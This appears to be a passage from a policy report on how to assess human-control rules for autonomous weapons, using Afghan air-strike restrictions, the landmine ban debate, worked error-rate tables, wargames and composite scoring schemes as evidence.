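The directive limited when people could use force, while a human-control rule changes who or what decides, so the 50% fall in casualties from air strikes is not an estimate of what such a rule would achieve. It is most relevant to the Geneva draft's limits on target types and area, since an army could program an autonomous weapon not to strike homes, much as McChrystal told his commanders to avoid bombing them. The weapon would not misread its instructions, but an anxious officer might still set tighter limits than the rule requires.

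Exceptions mattered as much in Afghanistan as in the proposal for a five-second decision window. A limit on force protects few civilians if most strikes can qualify as self-defence. In September 2009, two months after the directive, an air strike near Kunduz hit fuel tankers and killed about 30 civilians who had gathered to take fuel. ISAF then redefined "troops in contact" to stop forces from misapplying the self-defence criteria. American forces also had their own self-defence rules, which defined hostile intent more broadly than ISAF's did.

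In his report for CNA, Lewis uses incidents like these to argue that diplomats in Geneva pay too much attention to the person who pulls the trigger. By his analysis, about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, in which they deliberately attacked civilians they mistook for fighters. In the Uruzgan attack of February 2010, a Predator drone's crew followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours, until the vehicles were about 12 km from American troops. Image analysts had reported children, but that information never reached the ground force that decided to attack. As with the Minab school, more time would hardly have helped without the missing information.

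Lewis recommends using human judgement earlier. Planners can study what normal life in an area looks like, so that nobody mistakes farming for an ambush, or place snipers in advance so that troops are less likely to need a bomb. He draws the same conclusion from comparing drones with crewed aircraft. In data from mid-2010 to mid-2011, which Common Dreams also reported, the rate of civilian-casualty incidents was about ten times higher for drones, despite their good cameras and small weapons. Lewis blames a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing. The two kinds of aircraft may also have flown different missions, which a comparison of rates does not account for.

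He concludes that states should judge autonomous weapons by how often they hit the wrong people, compared with other weapons, and build a "safety net" of safeguards across the whole targeting process, including testing, policy and planning. Comparing error rates is a sensible way to measure success, and his cases show convincingly that a human decision at the last moment is not enough.

These cases are much weaker evidence that such a decision adds little. As with the Patriot shootdowns, we know of them because they ended badly, and Sewall and Lewis's team noted that ISAF usually asked only for bad news in its official reports. Even in Uruzgan, a last look probably saved some people. The helicopter pilots stopped shooting when they saw them run from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes like those Afghan women wear.

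## The military case for and against landmines

In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, the small mines that explode when a person steps on them or pulls a tripwire. A state that gives up a weapon by treaty has to judge its military value for decades ahead, whereas Petraeus could revise the Afghan directive after a year. Officers and analysts disagreed about how much an army would lose without these mines. This disagreement is relevant to the current talks on autonomous weapons because a soldier who lays a mine doesn't choose whom it will hit.

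### The Red Cross study

The best-known case against the military value of anti-personnel mines is the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996). Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, wrote most of it. He had been a combat engineer and weapons researcher before advising the United Nations on mine clearance. When the ICRC commissioned the study, it had already called for a total ban in 1994 because it believed the mines' harm to people far outweighed their limited military use.

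Blagden reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940, from the desert war in Egypt and Libya to the month of fighting between Ecuador and Peru in 1995. He used only public sources, such as military histories, officers' reports and his own observations from minefields. He asked whether armies had marked and mapped their mines as the rules required, whether the mines had delayed the enemy or affected the outcome, and what disadvantages they had for the side that laid them. He didn't score the answers on a common scale.

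He found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had a major effect on the outcome, and only marginal tactical value under demanding conditions. In Rhodesia, infiltrators with shovels crossed a mined belt 25 metres wide in about two hours. The government widened it to 300 metres and then to 2 km, but infiltrators still got through. In 1991 Iraq laid an estimated 9 million mines in Kuwait. American planners expected to need 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions, but the division that broke through took two hours.

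Mines also hurt the side that laid them. In the Korean War, five Australians became casualties in an unmarked minefield that Canadian troops had laid. Some patrols seem to have been so afraid of the safe lanes through their own minefields that they stopped at the edge, which left the position less secure.

Eight officers from eight countries, including Blagden, unanimously adopted the conclusions in Geneva in February 1996. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed them, among them General Sir Peter de la Billière, who commanded the British forces in the 1991 Gulf War. Twelve of the 55 were Peruvian and seven were Slovenian. None came from the United States, Russia, China or either Korea.

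Such a list shows that some experienced officers hold this view, but not how many. In January 1994 the ICRC had convened a different panel of military experts, who were also unanimous, but held that mines were legitimate weapons with no viable alternative. Some of the difference may be because the national experts of 1994 spoke about their own forces' practice, while the officers of 1996 took part in a personal capacity. Eight years later, a third group of ten officers from eight countries, including the United States and Ukraine, reviewed the study. According to a summary on the ICRC website, they reaffirmed it and went further, concluding that no circumstances justified using the mines.

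### What the historical record leaves out

Blagden's main test was very strict, because hardly any single weapon decides a war. A minefield that holds up an attack for twenty minutes may save a platoon without changing the result of the campaign. General Sir Hugh Beach, who endorsed the study, had told the British Parliament that the mines' effects were marginal but "not negligible", and not worth the suffering they caused. Beach was weighing military value against suffering, and someone who expects an invasion could accept his facts and still want the mines.

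The record also shows that armies often used mines badly. Rhodesian troops at first watched the border minefield and covered it with fire, but gave this up after a few months. The use of shovels against it therefore showed that an unguarded minefield is weak, as military doctrine already taught. Blagden answers that armies rarely manage to guard one. South African engineers talked their commanders out of a 30 km minefield in Namibia in 1988, partly because constantly watching its whole length and covering it with fire would have been practically impossible. They also estimated that an enemy could drive round it in 30 minutes. Blagden's argument is convincing for long borders, but less so for a few hundred metres in front of a defended position.

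If an enemy sees a minefield and cancels an attack, the mines have succeeded, but that success doesn't appear in a history of battles. Blagden also acknowledged that historians had paid the mines little attention, so a lack of recorded successes is weaker evidence against their effectiveness than it looks.

The military value of anti-personnel mines also depends on who attacks and how. Blagden dismissed Finland's claim that the mines were essential to its defence, because he expected an attack from the east to come mainly in armoured vehicles with modern breaching equipment. In a 1994 study commissioned by the Pentagon and quoted by Blagden, the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote that anti-personnel mines would be too valuable to consider restricting only if attackers reached close range, their infantry left their vehicles to assault on foot, and infantry and vehicles manoeuvred separately.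 The institute doubted that these assumptions would hold.

### The Korean scenario

The National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) reports that American commanders in Korea expected mines to be useful in a war there. Their reasons were that a North Korean attack might come with very little warning and in overwhelming numbers, that Seoul is close to the border, and that mines are well suited to blocking mountain routes. General John Tilelli, who commanded American forces there, told Congress in 1999 that the mines were "absolutely vital". But in 1996, 15 senior retired officers had called a ban militarily responsible in an open letter to President Clinton.

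Tilelli's statement is an expert judgement about a future battle. A combat model can make such a judgement explicit by calculating how long the mines delay the attackers and how many of them the defenders disable in that time. In a hypothetical example, defenders who can still fire disable four attackers a minute. This figure excludes attackers hit by the mines.

| Scenario | Delay in minutes | Attackers disabled per minute | Attackers disabled during the delay |
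|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry attack on foot | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Infantry attack after artillery has silenced the defenders | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicles with mine ploughs attack | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attackers go round the minefield | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Every row uses the same arithmetic, so the result depends largely on which scenario the modeller chooses. It also depends on what the mines are compared with. If barbed wire would have held the infantry for 15 minutes, the mines add only five minutes of delay and 20 disabled attackers, not 80. According to the ICRC study, wire covered by aimed fire delays troops about as well as mines, though it is slow to put up and maintain.

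An institution can influence both choices without falsifying anything. Blagden writes that armies had run extensive simulations of mines delivered by aircraft and artillery "to prove their cost-effectiveness", while their training exercises often played down the danger to their own troops. His own organisation wanted a ban and used the Gulf War as a prominent example. But the sceptical study for the Pentagon shows that an institution's interests don't always determine its findings.

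### The search for substitutes

President Clinton declined to sign the treaty in 1997 but said the United States would sign by 2006 if it could find and field suitable alternatives to the mines. The Pentagon then asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, what could replace them by that date.

The National Research Council's committee had neither the time nor the resources for independent modelling, so it used a score sheet to compare each alternative with an existing mine system on military effectiveness, humanitarian concerns, technical risk, changes in tactics, and cost. The committee called this analysis "admittedly subjective". The council also notes that the committee's list of what the mines can do came from introductory briefings. If those briefings overstated the mines' performance, the alternatives had to match a level of performance that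 the actual mines did not reach.

The headline *US Study Points to Need for Landmines Beyond 2006* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 2001) describes only part of the study's findings. The study committee expected no full equivalent by 2006 for mixed systems, in which anti-personnel mines stop soldiers from clearing anti-tank mines by hand. It judged that changes in tactics would not be enough without a significant increase in forces. Against soldiers on foot, however, it thought a new weapon with a human operator could match or outperform the old mines by 2006, if the Pentagon gave the programme enough priority.

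The two studies contradict each other less than their reputations suggest, because they asked different questions about different mines. Blagden asked whether mines had mattered in past wars, and the committee asked whether something else could do the same job within five years. Most mines in the wars Blagden studied stay dangerous for decades, while the American mines that the committee favoured destroy themselves after four hours to 15 days. The committee thought these mines so safe that some substitutes the treaty allows might be less humane. Blagden doubted that self-destruct devices would work reliably, and feared that armies would scatter such mines in huge numbers.

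### A minefield with an operator

Operator-controlled munitions are the closest precedent in the landmine debate for a human-control rule. The Ottawa Convention bans mines that their victims set off but permits similar munitions that a soldier fires. In the American design, a sensor detects an intruder and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire.

According to the National Research Council, a minefield that relies on an operator stops working if the enemy kills the operator or cuts the link. It adds that a single operator may struggle with too much information, bad weather can blind the cameras, and an electromagnetic pulse can disable the electronics. The American commander in Korea therefore asked for a "battlefield override switch", which would let the mines fire by themselves when he expected an overwhelming attack. The mines would destroy themselves within four hours of the switch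 being turned on. The committee agreed that the switch gave more flexibility, but concluded that even without it the weapon would have significant tactical advantages over the old mines and would endanger fewer friendly troops and civilians.

A human decision can make a weapon more effective when the automatic version is crude. Vernon Joynt, a South African mine-clearance specialist, told the ICRC that a person crossing a traditional minefield with three mines per metre of front has about a 10% chance of stepping on one, while a continuous line of sensors would detect nearly everyone. South African forces combined such sensors with munitions mounted on poles, which fired only after a soldier in an armoured post gave confirmation. Joynt claimed that the system caused no accidental deaths.

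Suppose an operated system stops 80% of infiltrators when it works and none when it doesn't. It does better than the minefield that stops 10% unless it is out of action more than seven-eighths of the time. This favours the operated system on a quiet border. In a mass attack, however, the artillery fire that precedes the infantry may kill the operator and cut the cables, so the system could fail when it is needed most. A failure rate averaged over a year would not show this risk.

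### The withdrawals since 2025

Tollefsen and Evans (2025) report in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* that five states have submitted notices of withdrawal from the treaty, citing national security and military necessity. The campaign group Humanity & Inclusion names them as Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and adds that Ukraine has declared a suspension, which the treaty does not allow.

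The military argument for landmines is that they delay attackers. According to Humanity & Inclusion's *Protecting Borders, Not Endangering Generations*, many European armed forces say that mines can give defenders a few extra minutes in forests. Gary Toombs, the group's technical director for mine clearance, accepts that even a short delay can be useful, but argues that systems the treaty permits can slow infantry just as well. A trial could test this by timing soldiers as they cross the same stretch of forest with dummy mines and with the permitted systems.

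Polish prime minister Donald Tusk has said his country aims to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours of a threat. Older mine-laying machines lay 200 mines an hour, according to the ICRC study, so one machine would take 15 hours to lay a kilometre at three mines per metre. Armies can scatter mines much faster by aircraft or artillery, but the study's experts considered it virtually impossible to mark and map mines laid that way.

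The ICRC has replied on legal and military grounds. Its *Anti-personnel mines* (2025) argues that leaving such treaties undermines the law of war when people most need it. Tollefsen and Evans, both of the ICRC, contend that technology has greatly reduced the mines' military relevance while the harm to civilians remains severe. An ICRC news release again cites Iraq's minefields of 1991. That example is a poor guide to war in a forest, because coalition forces were fighting in the desert and could bypass most of the minefields.

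Humanity & Inclusion points out that attackers can use drones to map a minefield almost instantly. But defenders can also use drones to watch a minefield and strike anyone held up in it. So many older minefields were useless because defenders didn't keep them under observation and fire, and drones might fix that. Drones could also strike attackers held up by wire, so they make wire a better substitute for mines too.

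The withdrawals show a change in government policy, not a new measurement of the mines' effect. Finland's case suggests a long-standing disagreement more than a new discovery. Its defence ministry called the mines essential in 1995, and in 2000 Finland was the only European Union member that had not signed the treaty. For all five states, a greater danger of invasion makes any effective defence more valuable, but it doesn't show that mines are better than the alternatives. Blagden's finding that the mines rarely influenced a war's outcome still stands, but his confidence that Finland would not need them looks much weaker because it depended on one prediction about how an enemy would attack.

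### Applying the lessons to a control rule

An army that objects to a human-control rule should compare the autonomous weapon with the best substitute the rule allows, including the extra soldiers and equipment the substitute needs. Comparing the autonomous weapon with no weapon repeats the mistake of crediting a minefield with all 80 disabled attackers.

Assessors should also name their scenarios before they calculate anything, and let critics and supporters of the rule each choose some. The Namibia and Korea cases led to opposite conclusions about mines, and both conclusions may be right, so averaging them would not help a commander in either place.

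Any conclusion needs a review date and a list of assumptions to check by then. The National Research Council gave separate answers for the years before and after 2006, so readers could tell when the first answer no longer applied. For a human-control requirement, reviewers might check whether jamming still cuts the operator's link as often as the assessors assumed. The reviewers should include officers who opposed the original conclusion.

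A state that bans a weapon loses whatever military capability the weapon's substitutes can't provide. Under a control rule, it keeps the weapon but loses some effectiveness when the operator delays, refuses or can't authorise a shot. Compliance with a control rule is also harder to check. Inspectors can count the mines in a depot, but the American design needed only different software to turn an operated minefield into an automatic one, and the committee recommended preparing both versions. An army that kept the automatic version could go back to it as soon as a war began.

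## Combining the methods in one assessment

The same human-control rule creates different problems for different forces. An air-defence crew that must approve every shot runs out of time, jamming may cut a drone pilot's link to the aircraft, and a headquarters that approves targets from a list needs more staff.

The benefits also differ. A reviewer who recognises a school prevents one mistaken attack without stopping the others. McChrystal's limits on bombing compounds in Afghanistan withheld force, which spared civilians but also some fighters his troops could lawfully have attacked. A failed link also prevents some mistaken attacks, but only by chance.

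An assessment should report a separate result for each mission a rule affects, because an average over all weapons would hide these differences. Suppose a force plans 900 strikes, 80 drone attacks and 20 missile interceptions in a month, and a new rule prevents 16 of the drone attacks and 12 of the interceptions but none of the strikes. The force loses only 28 of its 1,000 attacks, or 2.8%, but 12 missiles reach whatever the crews were defending. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, also separates the missions of hunting critical targets, stopping incoming missiles and denying terrain to the enemy.

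### Which method answers which question

No single method covers everything from a sensor's first detection to the outcome of a campaign.

| Question | Method | Data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many targets can a crew approve in time? | Time budget | Detection distances, speeds, measured decision times | Assumes alert operators and no false alarms |
| How often does the link fail before impact? | Trials under jamming | Every launch, including failures | The enemy changes its jamming |
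| How many errors do reviewers catch, and how many valid targets do they reject? | Experiments with planted errors | Officers' decisions on files with known answers | Participants know that nobody will die |
| How thorough are real reviews? | Approval logs | Review times, evidence seen, decisions, later findings | Secret, and few people investigate refused targets |
| Did an earlier restriction reduce harm? | Before-and-after comparison | Incidents, troop numbers, combat, by district | Other things changed at the same time |
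| What would the force use instead? | Comparison with substitutes | Performance and cost of the best permitted alternative | Depends on the scenario |
| What do lost attacks do to a campaign? | Campaign simulation | Results from the rows above, enemy strength and supplies | Small errors in the inputs can reverse the result |
| Can troops apply the rule under pressure? | Live exercise | Recorded runs with and without the rule | Expensive, so there are few runs |
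| How might an opponent react? | Wargame | Players' moves and their reasons | Depends on the players and the game's designers |

Assessors can also use one method to correct another. *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (2022) discusses designing models, simulations and wargames as families. For example, if players in a wargame respond to a human-control rule by jamming more, assessors can repeat the link trials with stronger jamming and use the new failure rate in the simulation.

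### One thousand opportunities

In this invented example, a weapon finds 1,000 objects that it would attack if nobody intervened. Of these, 900 are valid targets and 100 are mistakes. A new rule requires a person to approve each attack. The radio link works 80% of the time, and the weapon does not attack without it. The reviewer, the careful one from the experiments, rejects 5% of valid targets and 50% of mistaken ones.

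| | Valid attacks | Mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 900 | 100 |
| After link failures | 720 | 80 |
| After link failures and review | 684 | 40 |

The link prevents 180 valid attacks and 20 mistaken ones, or nine valid attacks lost for each mistake avoided. Review prevents 36 valid attacks and 40 mistaken ones, or 0.9 valid attacks lost for each mistake avoided.

Reporting only the totals, 216 valid attacks lost and 60 mistakes avoided, would mislead both sides of the debate. Opponents of the rule could blame human judgement for a loss that comes mostly from the radio, and supporters could credit it with 20 avoided mistakes that no person had noticed. The remedies also differ, since training could help reviewers recognise a tractor, but lost links call for a better radio.

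The next table changes one input at a time. The deferential reviewer rejects 1% of valid targets and 10% of mistaken ones.

| Change | Valid attacks lost | Mistakes avoided | Valid attacks lost per mistake avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 216 | 60 | 3.6 |
| Link works 95% of the time | 88 | 53 | 1.7 |
| Link works 50% of the time | 473 | 75 | 6.3 |
| Deferential reviewer | 187 | 28 | 6.7 |
| 70% of the objects are valid targets | 168 | 180 | 0.9 |
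| 99% of the objects are valid targets | 238 | 6 | 40 |

Suppose a government would accept the loss of up to five valid attacks for each mistake avoided. It would accept the rule in the original case, but not with the poor link, the deferential reviewer or the very accurate weapon. The weapon's accuracy matters most, for a reason that a formula makes clear:

valid attacks lost per mistake avoided = (valid targets / mistaken targets) × (share of valid attacks lost / share of mistakes avoided)

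In the original case this is 9 × (0.24 / 0.60) = 3.6. If 99% of the objects are valid, the first factor rises from 9 to 99 and the second doesn't change. With a limit of five, the government's answer changes once more than about 93% of the objects are valid. An assessor should therefore try hardest to find out how often the weapon would be wrong without a person. For Lavender and Maven, the only public figures are rough and second-hand.

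The example assumes that the link fails equally often for valid and mistaken targets. If jammers protect only real military equipment, all 200 failures could prevent valid attacks. The failures would then prevent no mistaken attacks, and 665 valid attacks and 50 mistaken ones would remain after review.

The example also assumes the force gets only one try at each object. If it sent a second drone whenever the link failed, and the new link also worked 80% of the time, a person could review 960 of the objects. About 821 valid attacks and 48 mistaken ones would remain. In practice, the jammer that stopped one drone would often stop the next, so the improvement would be smaller, and each retry would use another drone.

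The limit of five is arbitrary too, because it treats all mistakes alike. A government might give up five attacks on lorries to avoid bombing an empty barn, and many more to avoid bombing a school.

### From attacks to a campaign

Losing 24% of valid attacks doesn't necessarily make a force 24% less successful. Suppose the 900 valid targets are supply lorries on their way to the front, and three-quarters of attacks destroy their target. Without the rule, the force destroys 675 lorries and 225 reach the front. With the rule, it destroys 513 and 387 reach the front, which is 72% more.

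That matters if the enemy needs 300 lorries to keep an offensive going, because the rule then allows the offensive to continue. If the enemy needs 200 or 500, the rule changes nothing. A campaign simulation repeats such calculations day by day and includes the force's own losses, its ammunition and the enemy's reactions. The simulated commanders should know only what they could learn from their sensors and messages, because commanders who know the true situation never make the mistakes that a rule is meant to prevent.

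A small error in the inputs can reverse the result. If only 65% of attacks destroy their target, 315 lorries arrive even without the rule, enough for the offensive to continue. A simulation that set this rate at 75% would wrongly show the rule as the reason the offensive continued.

Live exercises can supply better inputs, since real soldiers get tired, misread screens and lose radio contact behind hills. In a US training exercise described by Breaking Defense (2021), soldiers from the 101st Airborne Division fought an opposing infantry battalion that had robotic vehicles. The vehicles did dangerous tasks, and the exercise showed what soldiers need from such machines. To test a control rule, organisers could have the same unit fight one day with an approval step and another day without it, but they would need to vary the order because soldiers improve with practice. Even then, a few days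 of mock combat would produce too few mistaken attacks to estimate their rate.

### A wargame with thinking machines

In a wargame, people play the governments or commanders on each side and respond to one another's moves. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, draws on a game set in a future where China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to counterbalance it, and all of them have autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could make a conflict escalate as quickly.

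The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, has published an account of the moves. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the Americans launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, while China only watched.

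China next tried a blockade. On its AI's instructions, it sent one destroyer to close one Japanese port. The Americans were bewildered and saw no point in it, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

Nobody had died until the allies decided that China had gone too far and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew. Wong recalls that the first deaths raised tensions and that "it was a different game after that". China fired missiles at the allied fleets around the islands, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The Americans said that they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

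RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the foundation's account, misunderstanding seems at least as important as speed. The Americans couldn't make sense of a one-ship blockade, and China may have seen little risk in destroying uncrewed machines.

China left many decisions to machines but still put crews in danger, while the allies mostly kept people in charge of decisions and used machines in forward positions. According to the foundation, the allies' approach was less likely to cause escalation, but it left China with the initiative. This is probably the most relevant result for a human-control rule, and anyone who fears that the rule would give an advantage to an opponent who ignores it can cite this result.

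This is weak evidence, though, because China also had a different aim and different forces, and the game can't separate their effects from the effect of human control. The side with people in charge also caused the first deaths, apparently on purpose. The designers could learn more by having the same players change sides, or by changing only the rule on human decisions and playing again.

### Possibilities, not rates

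Wong quotes Thomas Schelling, an economist who also designed wargames at RAND, on the point that even intelligent people can't list the things that haven't occurred to them. A game can bring some of those things to light. For example, few analysts would have thought of a blockade by one destroyer that baffles the other side, but once it has happened in a game, they can prepare for it. The game doesn't show whether this would happen in one crisis out of five or one out of five hundred.

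Repeating a wargame only partly solves this problem. CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) describes 24 runs of a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In most scenarios the invasion failed, though the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The share of failed invasions depends on which scenarios the designers chose, so it can't be read as the probability that an invasion would fail.

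A wargame's designers can also build its result into the rules. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial board game in which an American company fights a Russian one. Compared with both crewed and fully autonomous vehicles, remotely operated ones had clear disadvantages that the enemy could easily exploit. This is weak evidence of how much human control hampers a force, because the rules let the enemy jam the remote vehicles, while the autonomous ones, as a critique on MilitarySpot points out, "never failed to do what the players wanted". The critics call the result little more than a foregone conclusion. A fairer game would give the autonomous vehicles an error rate, perhaps with a dice roll that sometimes makes one attack a friendly vehicle or a civilian bus.

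Researchers can get closer to an experiment by running many short games and randomly varying a fact between them. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, had 214 national security experts play in 48 teams. In the scenario, a US carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait, and each team recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate, and they also varied how well trained the crew was. Neither fact significantly affected the teams' choices.

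If that holds in reality, an assessor can't assume that commanders will insist on closer human control of a less accurate weapon, which would be a reason to require that control in a rule. But with only about 24 teams on each side of the comparison, the researchers would probably have missed a difference as large as 50% versus 70%.

Language models could play thousands of such games cheaply. Lamparth and colleagues ran the same game with three of OpenAI's models. The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did, but differed from the experts on the rest and from one another. Their simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change what they did. Newer models may imitate people better, but a thousand runs would still show only how often a model makes a choice, and nobody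 knows how closely that matches how often a government would.

### An opponent who does not follow the rule

The hardest question about a human-control rule is what happens if only one side follows it. Some of the rule's effects don't depend on the opponent. In the worked example, review stops 40 mistaken attacks whether or not the opponent reviews its own attacks.

How much a human-control requirement hampers a force may well depend on the opponent. A force that hunts supply lorries loses the same number of attacks to the requirement however the enemy controls its own weapons. But if its drones and the enemy's are each trying to strike first, the force may lose its drones as well as the target while it waits ten seconds for approval. Assessors should therefore look for tasks in which both sides race to fire.

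An opponent can also exploit the rule without breaking it. If it knows that every attack needs a working link, it gains more from jamming. Suppose it reduces the link's reliability from 80% to 50%. The force then loses 473 valid attacks instead of 216, and the number lost per avoided mistake rises from 3.6 to 6.3. An assessment based on last year's jamming would underestimate these losses.

Where the enemy can cut off communications completely, a rule that requires approval for each engagement stops every attack. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that fully autonomous weapons are necessary for the American defence of Taiwan, because they can complete missions in such conditions. A more recent wargame suggests that one such weapon, the long-range underwater drone, would be useful but not decisive. Garlauskas (2026), in *Aquatic Tiger*, reports that these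 drones showed promise for surveillance, clearing mines and attacking in swarms at chokepoints, but were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait.

Limits on area, duration and target type, like those in the Geneva draft, don't require a link during the attack, so neither study is an argument against every human-control rule. A commander could comply with all three limits by releasing an underwater drone against warships in a particular strait for two days.

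States may also struggle to tell whether an opponent is complying. According to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), states could readily check the markings, positions and some weapons of each other's uncrewed vehicles by looking. They probably couldn't tell whether a vehicle was under remote control or operating by itself, since the difference is mostly in the software. A state might therefore abandon the rule because it wrongly suspects the other side of cheating. CNAS also expects both the United States and China to drop their own limits on autonomy under pressure in a large war.

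In RAND's game, players changed their weapons' autonomy settings to signal resolve. A rule requiring human approval could make that signal stronger, because a government that publicly suspended the rule would be taking a visible step towards war. If it changed the setting quietly, the opponent might miss the signal.

According to Breaking Defense, experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed vehicles even if China rejected them, or agreed to them and then broke them. These rules mainly prevent collisions and misunderstandings, so a navy gives up little by following them. The conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to a rule that prevents a quarter of valid attacks.

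CNAS gives another example of restraint that partly survived a breakdown in relations. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their border. Deadly clashes still occurred there starting in 2020, but the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms, which may have prevented more deaths.

Assessors could run the same wargame scenario in four versions: both sides follow the human-control rule, neither does, only the first does, or only the second does. The players wouldn't know whether the other side was complying. Observers would record when each side suspected cheating, how it responded, and whether the suspicion was correct. Assessors could use the results to list dangers and possible remedies, then look for better data on the dangers that seemed most serious.

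### The order of work

Many governments already assess the likely effects of new regulations, and the usual order of work suits a human-control rule fairly well.

1. **Define the rule.** State what a person must do, for which weapons, and what counts as one attack. If the wording is ambiguous, assess each plausible reading.
2. **Choose the baselines.** Compare the rule with present practice, with the same weapons without the rule, and with the force the state would otherwise build.
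3. **List the options.** These could include approval of each engagement, limits on area and duration, better training without a new rule, and no change. Allow the force to adapt under each option.
4. **Estimate ranges.** Give a low and a high value for each uncertain input and calculate how far the result moves.
5. **Monitor.** Decide before the rule takes effect what units will record.
6. **Review.** Set a date, and name the changes that would bring it forward.

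The fourth step often gives a less satisfying answer than a single estimate. In the worked example, if the link works 60–95% of the time and the reviewer may be careful or deferential, the force loses between 1.7 and 7.9 valid attacks for each mistake avoided. A government willing to lose at most five can't tell from this range whether to accept the rule, so it needs to test its links and reviewers before deciding.

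For monitoring, Deveraux suggests that the American military set up procedures for reporting and investigating unintended engagements by autonomous weapons, and keep a database of mishaps like its aviation safety database. Pilots and engineers could then learn from each other's accidents. If the database is used to monitor a control rule, it should also include refused attacks and near misses.

Secrecy causes problems at every step. A defence ministry can't publish how often its links fail, and it can't safely publish some of the conclusions either. In the worked example, the government's limit of five is exceeded when the link works less than about 66% of the time. An opponent who read this would know how much jamming it takes to make the rule unacceptable. The public version could describe the methods, list the inputs that matter most and give the conclusion in words, while a smaller group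 checks the numbers.

The choice of that group matters because the defence ministry has the data but may want the weapons, while campaigners usually want the rule and have no access to the data. A state audit office or a scientific academy whose staff have security clearance would be a better lead. It would need officers to explain how units work in practice and critics to challenge the assumptions. If two teams worked separately from the same secret data, a large gap between their results would show that the assessment depended heavily on judgement.

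### The trouble with a single score

Officials who have to compare many weapons may want one number for each. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose such a score for cyber weapons that choose their own targets. They rate each system from 0 to 1 on how well the state understands it, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it afterwards. The score is a weighted sum:

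score = 0.25 × understand + 0.25 × predict + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

A system passes if its score reaches a threshold that rises with the probability that the target is civilian. At a probability of 85%, the threshold is 0.875. The researchers scored eleven real cyber operations, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges. None passed, and the highest score was 0.66. A hypothetical, well-governed defensive system scored 0.91 and passed.

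They state that the weights are illustrative and not fitted to data. Small changes in such weights can reverse a comparison even when the ratings stay the same. Suppose weapon A rates 0.9 on everything except override, where it rates 0.5, and weapon B rates 0.7 on everything except override, where it rates 1. With a weight of 0.30 on override, B leads by 0.79 to 0.78. If the override weight falls to 0.25 and the others rise in proportion, A leads by 0.80 to 0.78.

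A sum also lets a high rating in one area hide a low rating in another. In an example from Nayak and colleagues, a system with 0.60 on override and perfect ratings on everything else scores 0.88 and passes, although its override is far below what their standard requires. They therefore also require a separate check of each part. The sum adds little once an assessor has made those checks.

The ratings are another source of uncertainty. Nayak and colleagues had a language model rate the same twelve cases in three separate runs. The three sets of ratings agreed closely and put all eleven real operations even further below the threshold. But the imaginary system also failed, scoring 0.80–0.82. The score seems able to identify very poor control but much less able to certify good control, as the researchers acknowledge.

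A table with separate columns for valid attacks lost, mistakes avoided, staff hours and own losses is harder to read than a single score, but it lets a minister see what one option gives up compared with another and disagree with an adviser about whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

### Duties that nobody may trade away

Some people object to the whole comparison because they believe that a machine that kills someone because a sensor found a match treats that person as an object, and that this violates human dignity however rarely the machine is wrong. Legal duties raise a similar problem. Soldiers may not kill prisoners, for example, even if doing so would win a battle sooner. People who hold the dignity view would object to a column headed "valid attacks lost per mistake avoided" because it weighs military benefit against something they think should never be traded for it.

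An assessor can answer much of this objection by treating such duties as fixed limits. The assessor first excludes any option that breaks the law, then calculates effects only for the rest. CNAS's *Autonomous weapons operational risk* (2021) takes a similar approach. It assumes that autonomous weapons can feasibly be used lawfully in at least some isolated situations, then compares their risks in those situations with the risks of weapons that keep a person in the loop.

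Composite scores are poorly suited to enforcing absolute limits. In Nayak and colleagues' formula, the threshold for a target that is certainly civilian is 0.98. A system that scored 0.99 would therefore pass, even though the law forbids attacking a civilian target whatever the score. They warn that passing doesn't prove compliance, but an outright prohibition on such attacks would avoid the problem.

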